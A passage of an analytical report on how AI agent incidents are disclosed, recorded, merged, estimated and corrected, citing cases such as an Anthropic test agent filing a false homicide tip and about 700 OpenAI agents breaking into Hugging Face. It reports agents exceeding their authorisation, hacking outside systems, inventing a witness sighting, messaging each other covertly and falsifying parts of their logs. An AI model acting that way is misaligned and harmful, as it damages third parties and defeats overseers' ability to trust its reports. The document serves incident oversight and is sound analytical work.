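| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 | 0 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 | 9 |
| Anthropic briefs the Force and publishes a report | 9 October | 83 | 11 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was closer to three months. A weekly check of the forms that Anthropic's test agents submitted might have shortened it by about two months.

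The nine days still need an explanation. Anthropic told the police that after discovering the tip, it ended the automated test and added a validation step to future tests. It contacted the police on a Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday, and the Force on Friday, when it also published its report. The timing suggests that the company prepared a single disclosure of several incidents, though it has not said so. Doing so may have made the public report more complete, but the police could have checked their tip records without knowing about the visa applications.

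SAFE's schedule gives a mixed verdict. If the confidential report was due four business days after detection, it was due on 2 October. Anthropic reached the police three business days after that date and the Force five business days after it. Yet it published its report 19 days before the 30-day deadline would have expired. A reader who judged the company only by its publication date would think that it had been quick. (SAFE's draft might not have required a report at all.)

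The notice was useful right away. The police used it to find the submission in the website's records and confirm that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Officials met the company the next day. Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, and the evidence supports that in this case. But neither the company nor the police could have known this during the nine days, because only the police could see what had happened to the tip. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have searched for a witness who did not exist.

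### The Australian Medicare portal

The dates are less exact for the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent got in during June 2026, OpenAI found the breach in August, and it told the Australian authorities on 10 September. With only the months for the first two events, each interval has a range:

- From action to detection took between 32 and 91 days.
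- From detection to notice took between 10 and 40 days.
- The Australians' total wait was between 72 and 101 days.

Even the best case is slow by SAFE's standard. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 31 August, four business days would have ended on 4 September. The reason for the delay matters, but the dates don't show it. OpenAI's staff may have needed time to confirm that the traffic came from their agent and to establish which files it had reached, but they could have sent a short warning in the meantime.

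The detection interval also depended on luck, since the June breach might have stayed hidden much longer if the Hugging Face intrusion had not prompted a search. Detection intervals cover only detected incidents, so a company's average can get worse when it starts searching more thoroughly and finds old ones.

In Philadelphia and Australia the affected party was also part of a government, so it is easy to confuse the second interval with the third. The Philadelphia police were notified because they own the website that had received a false tip. They do not regulate AI developers, and notifying them did not inform anyone who could compare the event with other incidents.

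### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Two cases are too few to show how long disclosure typically takes. The broadest figures come from a ledger compiled by staff at Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents. It covers 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure by the company involved was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

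Companies also left out much of what another developer would need. They fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%) and the exact model and version in only about seven (12%). Manifold found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-ups, which include the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the reasoning settings.

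These figures describe publication and may be a poor guide to notification. A company might have told the affected party on the second day and published on the seventieth, or given an investigator the system prompt but left it out of a blog post. Manifold also counts from the agent's action, so the median combines slow detection with slow disclosure. Philadelphia would count as 83 days, and so would a case in which a company noticed its agent's mistake the same evening and hid it for 12 weeks.

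The median is probably too low, because an incident enters the ledger only after somebody has made it public. If an agent misbehaved on 1 September, the incident could be in the ledger of 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days. An incident disclosed after 120 days will not appear until the end of December, and one that the company never discloses will not appear at all.

Manifold also benefits commercially if companies think that incidents are common and disclosures are poor, though this does not make its numbers wrong. Others can check the dates fairly easily, but whether a company "fully" disclosed a root cause is a judgement. The 24% figure would be more convincing if a second group had independently coded the same incidents.

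In August a member of Congress asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, and whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company's reply did not address the question. An answer would have given a count that included incidents never made public, which a ledger of public reports cannot provide.

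### Speed and accuracy

An early notice may be wrong because the operator may not yet know whether its agent took any data, or even whether the traffic came from its agent. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but he also called disclosure a balancing act and thought the right delay depended on the type of incident and the time needed to fix the weakness. A detailed public report released before the fix could help somebody else exploit the weakness.

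A simple calculation shows why the right delay differs between recipients. Suppose there is a probability q that an exposure is real, and that the operator needs d more days to be certain. If the exposure is real, each day without a warning costs the recipient L. If it is not, a needless warning costs F. Warning at once is better on average when:

q × d × L > (1 − q) × F

This is the same as q > F / (F + d × L).

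It is reasonable to warn an affected party on weak evidence and to ask for stronger evidence before publication, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent may have copied a customer's passwords, and the investigation will take nine days. Each day of real exposure costs the customer $3,000, and a needless password reset costs $5,000, so the operator should warn the customer if the chance of exposure is above about 16%. A false public report would do $100,000 of damage, and readers would lose only $1,000 a day by waiting 30 days for certainty, so the threshold for publishing is about 77%.

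The calculation leaves out the operator's own interests. Even a correct warning may bring a lawsuit or bad press, while other people bear most of the losses from waiting. An operator that considers only its own losses will therefore wait too long. A fixed deadline for notifying the affected party partly corrects this, because the operator can no longer choose how long to wait.

Staged reports make early notice less risky, and the EU's Code of Practice already uses them. After the initial report, a developer updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then has 60 days to send a final report. SAFE's deadlines could serve the same purpose if each statement carried a level of confidence, as a good record does. Applied to the false tip, they might have produced these messages:

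| Stage | What Anthropic could have stated | What it could have left open |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the police, within a day or two | Our model sent this tip at this time, and it is false (high confidence). We have stopped the test (high) | Whether anyone acted on the tip. Whether the model sent others |
| Confidential report, within four business days | The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms (high). The loose instructions contributed (medium) | Why the model invented a sighting |
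| Preliminary public report, within 30 days | The tip went to spam, and the police found no breach of their systems (high, because the police confirmed it) | Whether changes to training will prevent a repeat |
| Remediation update, within 90 days | How the new validation step has performed | Rare failures that the new checks have not yet caught |

The first message would have required only the model's transcript and the website's address, which Anthropic presumably had on 28 September. Sending it would also have helped the investigation, since the police could have said at once that the tip went to spam.

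Notifying people in stages has drawbacks. Each update takes staff time, and people may remember a mistaken first report better than its correction. Companies could also treat "low confidence" as permission to speculate, or send a vague first notice that meets the deadline without telling the recipient what to do. It would help to require the first notice to include at least what the agent touched, when, whether it has stopped, and whom to contact. If a later notice changes any of this, the operator should tell everyone who received the earlier version.

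Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the standard entries software companies already publish for known security flaws are a decent, if imperfect, guide to what an AI disclosure should contain. He would put customers' safety first, which often means contacting the people who use the software before telling the public. For agents, that principle has to extend to people who are not customers. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers in this case, so a notice to users would not have reached them.

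## Checking records for errors and estimating what is missing

Later reports may correct an early notice, contradict it or turn out to describe a different event. A record holder that files every report as it arrives will get its totals wrong and sometimes attribute an incident to the wrong company. The record holder should look for six kinds of error.

| Error | How it shows | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
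| Event never reported | Outsiders find incidents that the operator did not disclose | Search old logs, compare separate lists, estimate the total |
| Duplicate | Entries share a date, a target or an unusual detail | Match identifiers such as passwords and server times, then ask a person to confirm |
| Wrong attribution | The supposed operator disputes it, or the only evidence is a resemblance | Compare the affected party's logs with the operator's |
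| Wrong severity | Later reports describe more or less damage | Keep the facts apart from the rating, and have a second person rate them |
| Missing field | Blanks, or guesses where there should be blanks | Count the blanks in each field and ask whoever holds the evidence |
| Count mistaken for a rate | A rising total with no figure for use | Divide by runs, users or agent-hours, and ask whether reporting has changed |

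Unreported incidents are the hardest to find because there is no entry to check. Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that independent investigators had found several undisclosed websites where OpenAI's agents appeared to have left one another messages. OpenAI said it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", which may be true but does not rule out smaller incidents.

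### Merging the reports on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for practising these checks because the affected party, the operator and outside investigators all published accounts of it. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its infrastructure but not who was running it. It thought the agents might be using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither guess was right, as OpenAI had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. A record made on 16 July would have been more accurate with the operator and model left blank than with either guess filled in.

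OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records through a detail that few others could have known. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software blogger Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. A shared date would have been much weaker evidence, since several attackers may probe a large website in the same week.

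OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. METR published its own investigation the same day. A merged record would combine the accounts like this:

| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | August reports | Merged entry and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI, high |
| Models | Unknown | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Both, high |
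| Entry to production systems | "Over a weekend" | 11 to 13 July | 11 to 13 July, high |
| Detection | Earlier that week | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July | Affected party by 13 July, operator on 19 July, high |
| Agents involved | A "swarm", no number | About 700 | About 700, medium |
| Systems reached | Several internal clusters | 41 production servers, four private code repositories | August figures, high |
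| Category | Attack by an unknown party | Unintended actions during a test | Control incident, high |

The last row matters for anyone who compiles statistics. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, presented the event as an early case of AI-led hacking. An editor who relied on it would reasonably have filed the incident under malicious use. That classification was wrong a day later, although the agents' actions had not changed.

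Some published counts look contradictory because they measure different things. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 logged events. Fortune (2026) later reported 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and Dubach got 17,613 in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's later timeline. These three figures are probably the same count at different levels of precision. But Hugging Face's first post also mentioned "tens of thousands" of actions, a larger figure that Axios repeated.

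METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Adding the 70,000 to Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions would be a mistake, because a message between agents is not an action against Hugging Face. Dividing the 17,613 actions by 700 to get a figure per agent is also risky, because Hugging Face counted the actions it could recover, METR counted agents in OpenAI's data, and the two sets may not cover the same activity.

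The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Some of this confusion may have arisen because two models were involved, and a single model can power hundreds of agents at once. The article also reported that the attack took place over six days. The message board was active for that long in the period METR studied, but METR dates the attack itself from 11 July.

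Sources also differ on the start date. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date. Hugging Face's timeline probably explains the difference. According to Dubach, it places the first recovered action on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and the entry to production systems on 11 July. The record should include both dates, with what happened on each, and the time zone, because 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco.

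Hugging Face first described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. By August, the damage looked greater. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had run code on 41 production servers and fully controlled at least one machine. The first description was not false, but a severity rating based on it might have been too low. Dating each rating in the record lets readers tell which facts the assessor had.

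Merging can also go too far. OpenAI's report mentions several other events that need their own records, with links to this one:

- In May, agents in other work used exposed Hugging Face access tokens that belonged to other people. OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in a test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
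- During the July campaign, agents also attacked one other outside service.
- Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and, according to Axios, could read 956 stored secrets.

Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they rely on the same data. METR's investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew partly on their findings for its own report, then confirmed the figure of 700 agents. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same investigation, posted on a second website because a Redwood researcher took part. An editor who counted OpenAI, METR and Redwood as three separate confirmations would be far too confident in the figure. Hugging Face's logs are a more independent check, though they cannot show how many agents OpenAI was running.

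METR reports that its data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the log, so that it showed a different command from the one they ran. For these reasons, the merged record lists the number of agents with only medium confidence.

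### An unproven attribution in Canada

Transluce, one of the evaluators that later signed an agreement with OpenAI, reported that AI agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. No shared credential established who was behind the attempts. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that Transluce's evidence included 899 requests to the site's search service, which a Portuguese web archive had captured. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) adds that the requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911 and that only 13 contained attack code, so a record of "899 attacks" would overstate the number by a factor of about 69. The Canadian authorities found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems.

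Transluce noticed that the tactics resembled other activity from the same period that it had attributed to OpenAI, but it wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". This was sensible, because agents from different developers may behave alike when they face the same obstacle, so similar tactics can only suggest who the operator is. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. The Associated Press still described the attribution as uncertain in its timeline of 24 October.

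A database should list the operator as unknown and put OpenAI in a separate field for suspected operators, marked as low confidence, with the reason for the suspicion. Without that field, a search for OpenAI's incidents would either miss the case or include it as though OpenAI's role were certain.

OpenAI could help settle the question by searching its outgoing traffic for the archived requests. If hundreds of search terms and times matched, little doubt would remain. Finding no matches would clear OpenAI only if its logs for those two days were complete.

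### Building records from the news

Most public incident records come from journalism rather than operators' reports. Volunteers submit articles, legal filings and other public material to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into numbered incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group reads.

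The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes its articles from a news service that processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Many of these entries repeat one another, so the counts don't show that the monitor covers six times as much as the AI Incident Database.

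This is partly because the monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window. If a newspaper returns to an event a month later, the software may treat the new article as a separate incident. The monitor also picks up articles about a general type of harm rather than a specific incident.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much duplicates and general articles inflate the count of reports about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They found 77 matching entries in the monitor for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles. The eight entries for 2024 were reduced to one case. The raw count therefore rose nearly tenfold in a year, while the cleaned count rose from one to three, too few cases to show a trend.

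Human editors avoid many of these duplicates, but their records have other problems. The same researchers found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Six described individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mainly because of two composites, the researchers' software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the 12 entries, compared with two the year before. Sean McGregor, one of the researchers, founded the database, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

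A security test by Britain's AI Security Institute shows how easily one event could be counted more than once. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reported that models took 19 malicious actions during the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by OpenAI's Sol. The institute and both developers each gave an account of it. An editor who filed each account separately would record three incidents and, if all the totals were entered, 38 actions instead of 19. OpenAI's post also described a separate incident at the testing firm Irregular, as Willison (2026) pointed out, so that post belonged in two records. In October, long after the monitor's four-day window had closed, Anthropic published further findings about what appears to be the same test.

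Dates can mislead in both collections. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case, reported in the news in October 2022, about a Kansas police officer who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. A similar case from California was added the same week, perhaps because somebody was looking for other examples. A chart by date of entry would show both as new incidents in September 2026. The OECD monitor used a different method before November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so a jump in its counts around that month may be due more to the software than to any change in AI.

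Neither collection can include incidents that never become public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an incident must meet to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge that it meets the definition. If 70% of the incidents reaching each stage passed it (an invented figure), about 12% would pass all six. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking customer is much more likely to end up in a database than a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press.

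Adding another database helps less when it draws on the same sources as existing ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, both rely mainly on news and trade media. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). But AIAAIC also accepts controversies, and the two collections use different data fields, so the difference of 248 entries does not show how many incidents the AI Incident Database missed.

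### When classifiers disagree

Even a complete set of records will produce bad statistics if people sort the same events differently. A record holder can measure this by having two people classify the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree can be flattering, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two editors each mark 90% of records as "minor" and agree on 90% of records, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.44.

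Classifying AI harms is difficult even for specialists. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked the labels that a language model had given to 60 Reddit posts about AI harms. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts before discussing their differences. After discussion, they judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct. This is encouraging, but the researchers could see the model's labels when judging them, and the figure does not count labels the model missed.

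Very high agreement scores also need checking. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify the work tasks involved in 286 incidents. The first attempt fell short of the researchers' target on a sample of 100 incidents, so they refined the instructions and tried the same 100 again, and kappa rose to 0.97. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test, because the new instructions may have suited those 100 incidents better than others.

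Recording where classifiers disagree can help editors find errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models vote on the category of 6,639 incidents and marked the cases where they disagreed. A network could send those cases to human editors first. It should still check a sample of the unanimous ones, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. According to the study, its categories for AI harms, which rely on 342 incidents written up in a journalistic style, are less well measured than its security categories.

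Another tool, described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*, stores a short justification for each decision. Its developers say it still misclassifies some incidents, but an editor can read the justification to see where the reasoning went wrong.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

A record holder can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has tags. Researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

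The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose operators have reported 40 incidents, affected parties have reported 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The operators' list then contains 12 of the affected parties' 30, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents they share. The lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Chapman's formula, which is commonly used for small samples, gives an approximate 95% interval of 65 to 129 for the total number of incidents.

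The method is very sensitive to matching errors. If the record holder fails to match three of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because the two reports give different dates, the estimate becomes 40 × 30 / 9, or about 133. This error alone raises the estimated number of incidents missing from both lists from 42 to 72. The new estimate is also outside the original interval, which accounts for chance but not for matching errors. False matches have the opposite effect. Three would raise the overlap to 15 and lower the estimate to 80.

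The calculation also assumes that each incident is equally likely to enter a list and that being on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the same press coverage break both assumptions. Suppose there are 200 incidents, but the press covers only 80 and both lists rely entirely on the press. Lists of 40 and 30 should then share about 15 incidents (40 × 30 / 80), and the formula gives a total of 80. That is a good estimate of the number of incidents in the press, but it leaves out the other 120.

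Two errors can also partly offset each other, which makes both harder to notice. If the record holder misses three of those 15 matches, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimate returns to 100. That looks more plausible than 80 but is still only half the true number.

Statisticians can allow for these problems. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) developed a model for lists that influence each other and for people who differ in their chance of appearing on a list. The model was applied to illness after the September 11 attacks and the Gulf War, and suggested that more cases were missing than earlier studies had found. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combined several reporting systems and estimated missing incidents separately by period or region. A network could similarly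 make separate estimates for sudden break-ins and slow harms, because the two have very different chances of reaching the news.

Choosing the lists carefully would help too. One list could hold incidents that operators found by searching their own logs, and the second those that affected parties found through their own alarms, since these methods are fairly separate. The July intrusion could go on both lists because Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed signs of it before they shared information. The false police tip in Philadelphia could not go on the second list, because the police learned of it from Anthropic. If a record holder added to the second list every incident whose affected party had received a notice, the overlap would be artificially large and the estimate too low.

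A record holder can test its method for estimating missing incidents by hiding some that it already knows about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes such a test for road accidents. The researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal collisions as ordinary crashes. They then compared the estimated gap with the gap they had created, and checked how many of the hidden crashes the model could still find. For AI incidents, a network could remove a quarter of its confirmed cases from one list and see whether the estimated total stays about the same. This would reveal a fragile method, but it would not reproduce the reasons real incidents go unreported.

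### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of times people run an agent. In the next example, which uses invented figures, reports triple while the agents become safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
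|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 60 |
| Share recorded | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Actual incidents per million runs | 50 | 30 |

This may have happened in 2026, when the log searches that followed the Hugging Face intrusion would have raised the number of recorded incidents even if the agents had behaved no worse than before. A record holder can partly correct for this by grouping incidents by the date of the action and noting when each operator began a new search. It can also track incidents that people would probably have noticed without a search, such as those that interrupted a public service.

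Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million relevant conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore grew by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

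The result depends heavily on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. The researchers took the share of bad responses from those tests and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. If the tests understated the share of bad responses from the newer models, the fall would be smaller. The researchers rated their confidence as medium, and their statistical model gave the "mitigating" label a weight of only 58.6%.

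The right unit of exposure depends on the harm. The number of runs suits evaluations, and the number of users or conversations may suit psychological harm. For agents that work unsupervised for long periods, agent-hours are often better. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in 100,000 runs. If the first developer's runs last six minutes and the second's last five hours, the first has one incident per 1,000 agent-hours and the second has one per 50,000.

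A network also needs a consistent unit for counting incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion could count as one incident or as about 700 misbehaving agents. Either may be reasonable, but a network that counted incidents for one developer and agents for another could not compare the two developers.

Anthropic has published one of the few figures with a denominator. According to the Associated Press timeline, it found three break-ins when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. With only three events, a 95% interval runs from roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the break-ins as independent although they had a common cause in the test set-up. Most of the runs may also have had no internet connection, in which case they were not really exposed to this risk. The rate among connected runs would be more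 useful to another developer.

Members of a network could regularly report such denominators, giving the number of runs, users and agent-hours for each model version and period, with separate totals for agents that had internet access or permission to change files. If companies regard these numbers as commercial secrets, the record holder could publish only combined rates.

Mengesha and colleagues also recommend writing the question down before counting anything. In their template, the question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For the break-ins, the question might be how many of the test runs with a working internet connection entered an outsider's system in each quarter. Sometimes the available data are not enough to answer such a question. The researchers could not classify the trend in cyberattacks, partly because failed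 attacks usually go unreported and attackers do not disclose how often they try.

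## Disputing, correcting and withdrawing records

After an editor finds a likely error in a record, somebody has to decide whether to change it. The operator usually has the best evidence, but it also has an interest in making the incident look less serious. A network therefore needs a procedure that lets operators correct mistakes without giving them control of the record.

### A correction procedure

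The visa applications make a good example because press accounts disagree about the year of the August batch. Suppose a shared record gives the date as August 2025, citing PJ Media, and Anthropic says the correct year is 2026. (This dispute is hypothetical.) The network could handle it in six steps:

1. **Dispute:** Anthropic identifies the exact statement it thinks is wrong and supplies evidence, such as the time stamps in its transcripts.
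2. **Mark:** Within three business days, the record holder marks the year as disputed.
3. **Answer:** PJ Media, as the source, has 30 days to explain where its date came from.
4. **Decision:** Two reviewers who work for neither Anthropic nor PJ Media accept the change, refuse it or list the year as unresolved. They give written reasons.
5. **New version:** The record holder publishes version 2 and keeps version 1 readable, with a note of what changed and when.
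6. **Notice:** The record holder tells everyone who received version 1.

PJ Media has no duty to the network and may never reply. If it doesn't, the reviewers should not decide the question in Anthropic's favour by default. They could also ask the State Department, which should have server logs of when the forms arrived.

The mark in step 2 covers only the year because nobody disputes that the department received the applications. If the mark covered the whole record, a company could cast doubt on an embarrassing incident by disputing a trivial detail.

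Some errors need action in less than 30 days. If a record contains a working password, the record holder should hide the password at once. If a company offers evidence that it was not the operator, the record holder could move the company's name to the field for suspected operators until the reviewers decide.

The record holder should withdraw a record that duplicates another or describes an event that never happened. It should keep the record's number, with the reason for withdrawal and a link to any record that replaces it. Otherwise, someone who finds the number in an old report cannot tell what happened to the record. Fixing the flaw behind an incident is not a reason to withdraw its record, because other companies may still have that flaw.

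### Correcting facts without vetoing lessons

SAFE's draft would let an affected organisation correct facts but not veto the lessons. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. A veto could therefore deprive every other member of a defence. The affected organisation needs a chance to check the facts because it knows its own systems better than SAFE's analysts do. If the analysts misunderstood how an agent got in, they might advise other companies to protect the wrong thing.

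Writing in CircleID, Accascina argues for a similar division. He would let the organisation correct errors and point out concrete risks, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. Lessons would be public by default, and any exception would be temporary and open to review. The time limit seems especially useful, since a company could otherwise keep citing a security risk long after it had fixed the flaw.

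The rule is harder to apply when a lesson depends on an embarrassing fact. Two of the three companies that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had not noticed, which suggests that other companies should check their own monitoring. One of the two might ask SAFE to write that it "had not yet confirmed" the intrusion. That would be a factual correction if an employee had already been investigating an alarm, but otherwise it would only be a request for kinder wording.

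Analysts who need a company's help with the rest of an investigation might accept the kinder wording it proposes. After several such exchanges, the report could become a statement negotiated with the company. An operator has even more reason to bargain. A developer that would rather blame its test set-up than its model could challenge every sentence about the model's reasoning as a factual error.

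SAFE could reduce this risk by requiring evidence for each change and allowing only one round of comments. It could also publish which requests it accepted and refused, and print the organisation's reply beside any finding still in dispute. Some bargaining would probably remain, because analysts may soften a draft before the organisation sees it.

### How US credit reporting handles disputes

US credit bureaus have long experience of the same problem. The bureau is the record holder, the consumer is the subject, and the source is usually a lender, which the law calls a *furnisher* of information. A consumer who thinks an entry is wrong can dispute it free of charge under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which then sets these duties:

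| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Send the dispute to the furnisher | 5 business days |
| Furnisher | Investigate, report back, and send any correction to every national bureau that received the error | Before the bureau's deadline |
| Bureau | Investigate, and correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify | Generally 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information |
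| Bureau | Tell the consumer the result | 5 business days after finishing |

If the bureau keeps the entry, the consumer can add a short statement, and later reports must note the dispute. After a deletion or statement, the consumer can also ask the bureau to notify certain past recipients of the report, including employers who received it in the previous two years and lenders who received it in the previous six months.

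A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study measured how often credit reports contain errors. Researchers randomly selected 1,001 consumers, and a study associate helped each one review their reports from the three national credit bureaus. Participants could then dispute any error that might affect their credit standing. FICO, a credit-scoring company, rescored the reports with possible errors, and the researchers compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

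The counts below come from Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*. Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013) explains the last group.

| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report modified after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score | 129 | 13% |
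| Had a score change large enough to affect how lenders saw their risk | 52 | 5% |

The FTC has also described the last group as about 20% of the consumers who identified errors. Both percentages are right, because 52 is about 5% of 1,001 and about 20% of 262.

The 21% is only an approximate error rate. A bureau may have deleted some correct entries because the lender could not verify them, and consumers have little reason to dispute mistakes that help them. Participants also had assistance that most people lack. In a follow-up study, the FTC found that some consumers still believed the disputed information on their reports was wrong after the dispute process.

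An AI network could adopt the separate duties for record holder and source, the fixed deadlines, and the requirement to correct every database that received the error. In the study, only about a fifth of the people who found an error moved to a different level of risk, so reviewers could start with disputes that would change an incident's attribution or severity.

The rule about deleting unverifiable information would be dangerous for AI incidents. A lender that ignores a dispute loses its own claim, which is reasonable. But an AI operator is often both the subject of the record and the only party with the logs, so it could get a true statement deleted by withholding them. It would be better to keep the statement, lower its confidence level and note who did not answer.

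Credit disputes are also usually simpler than disputes about AI incidents. Whether a borrower missed a payment in March has a definite answer, but competent investigators may disagree about why an agent kept working on a real website. A credit bureau knows which lenders bought a report, but nobody can list everyone who has copied a public incident record. Consumers also have legal rights against bureaus, while members of a voluntary AI network would have to rely mainly on its contracts.

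### Disputed and rejected entries in CVE

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software flaws, is a closer model. MITRE, a non-profit, runs its secretariat with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nearly 500 organisations, called numbering authorities, can give a flaw a CVE number and publish a record of it. Many are software companies that do this for their own products.

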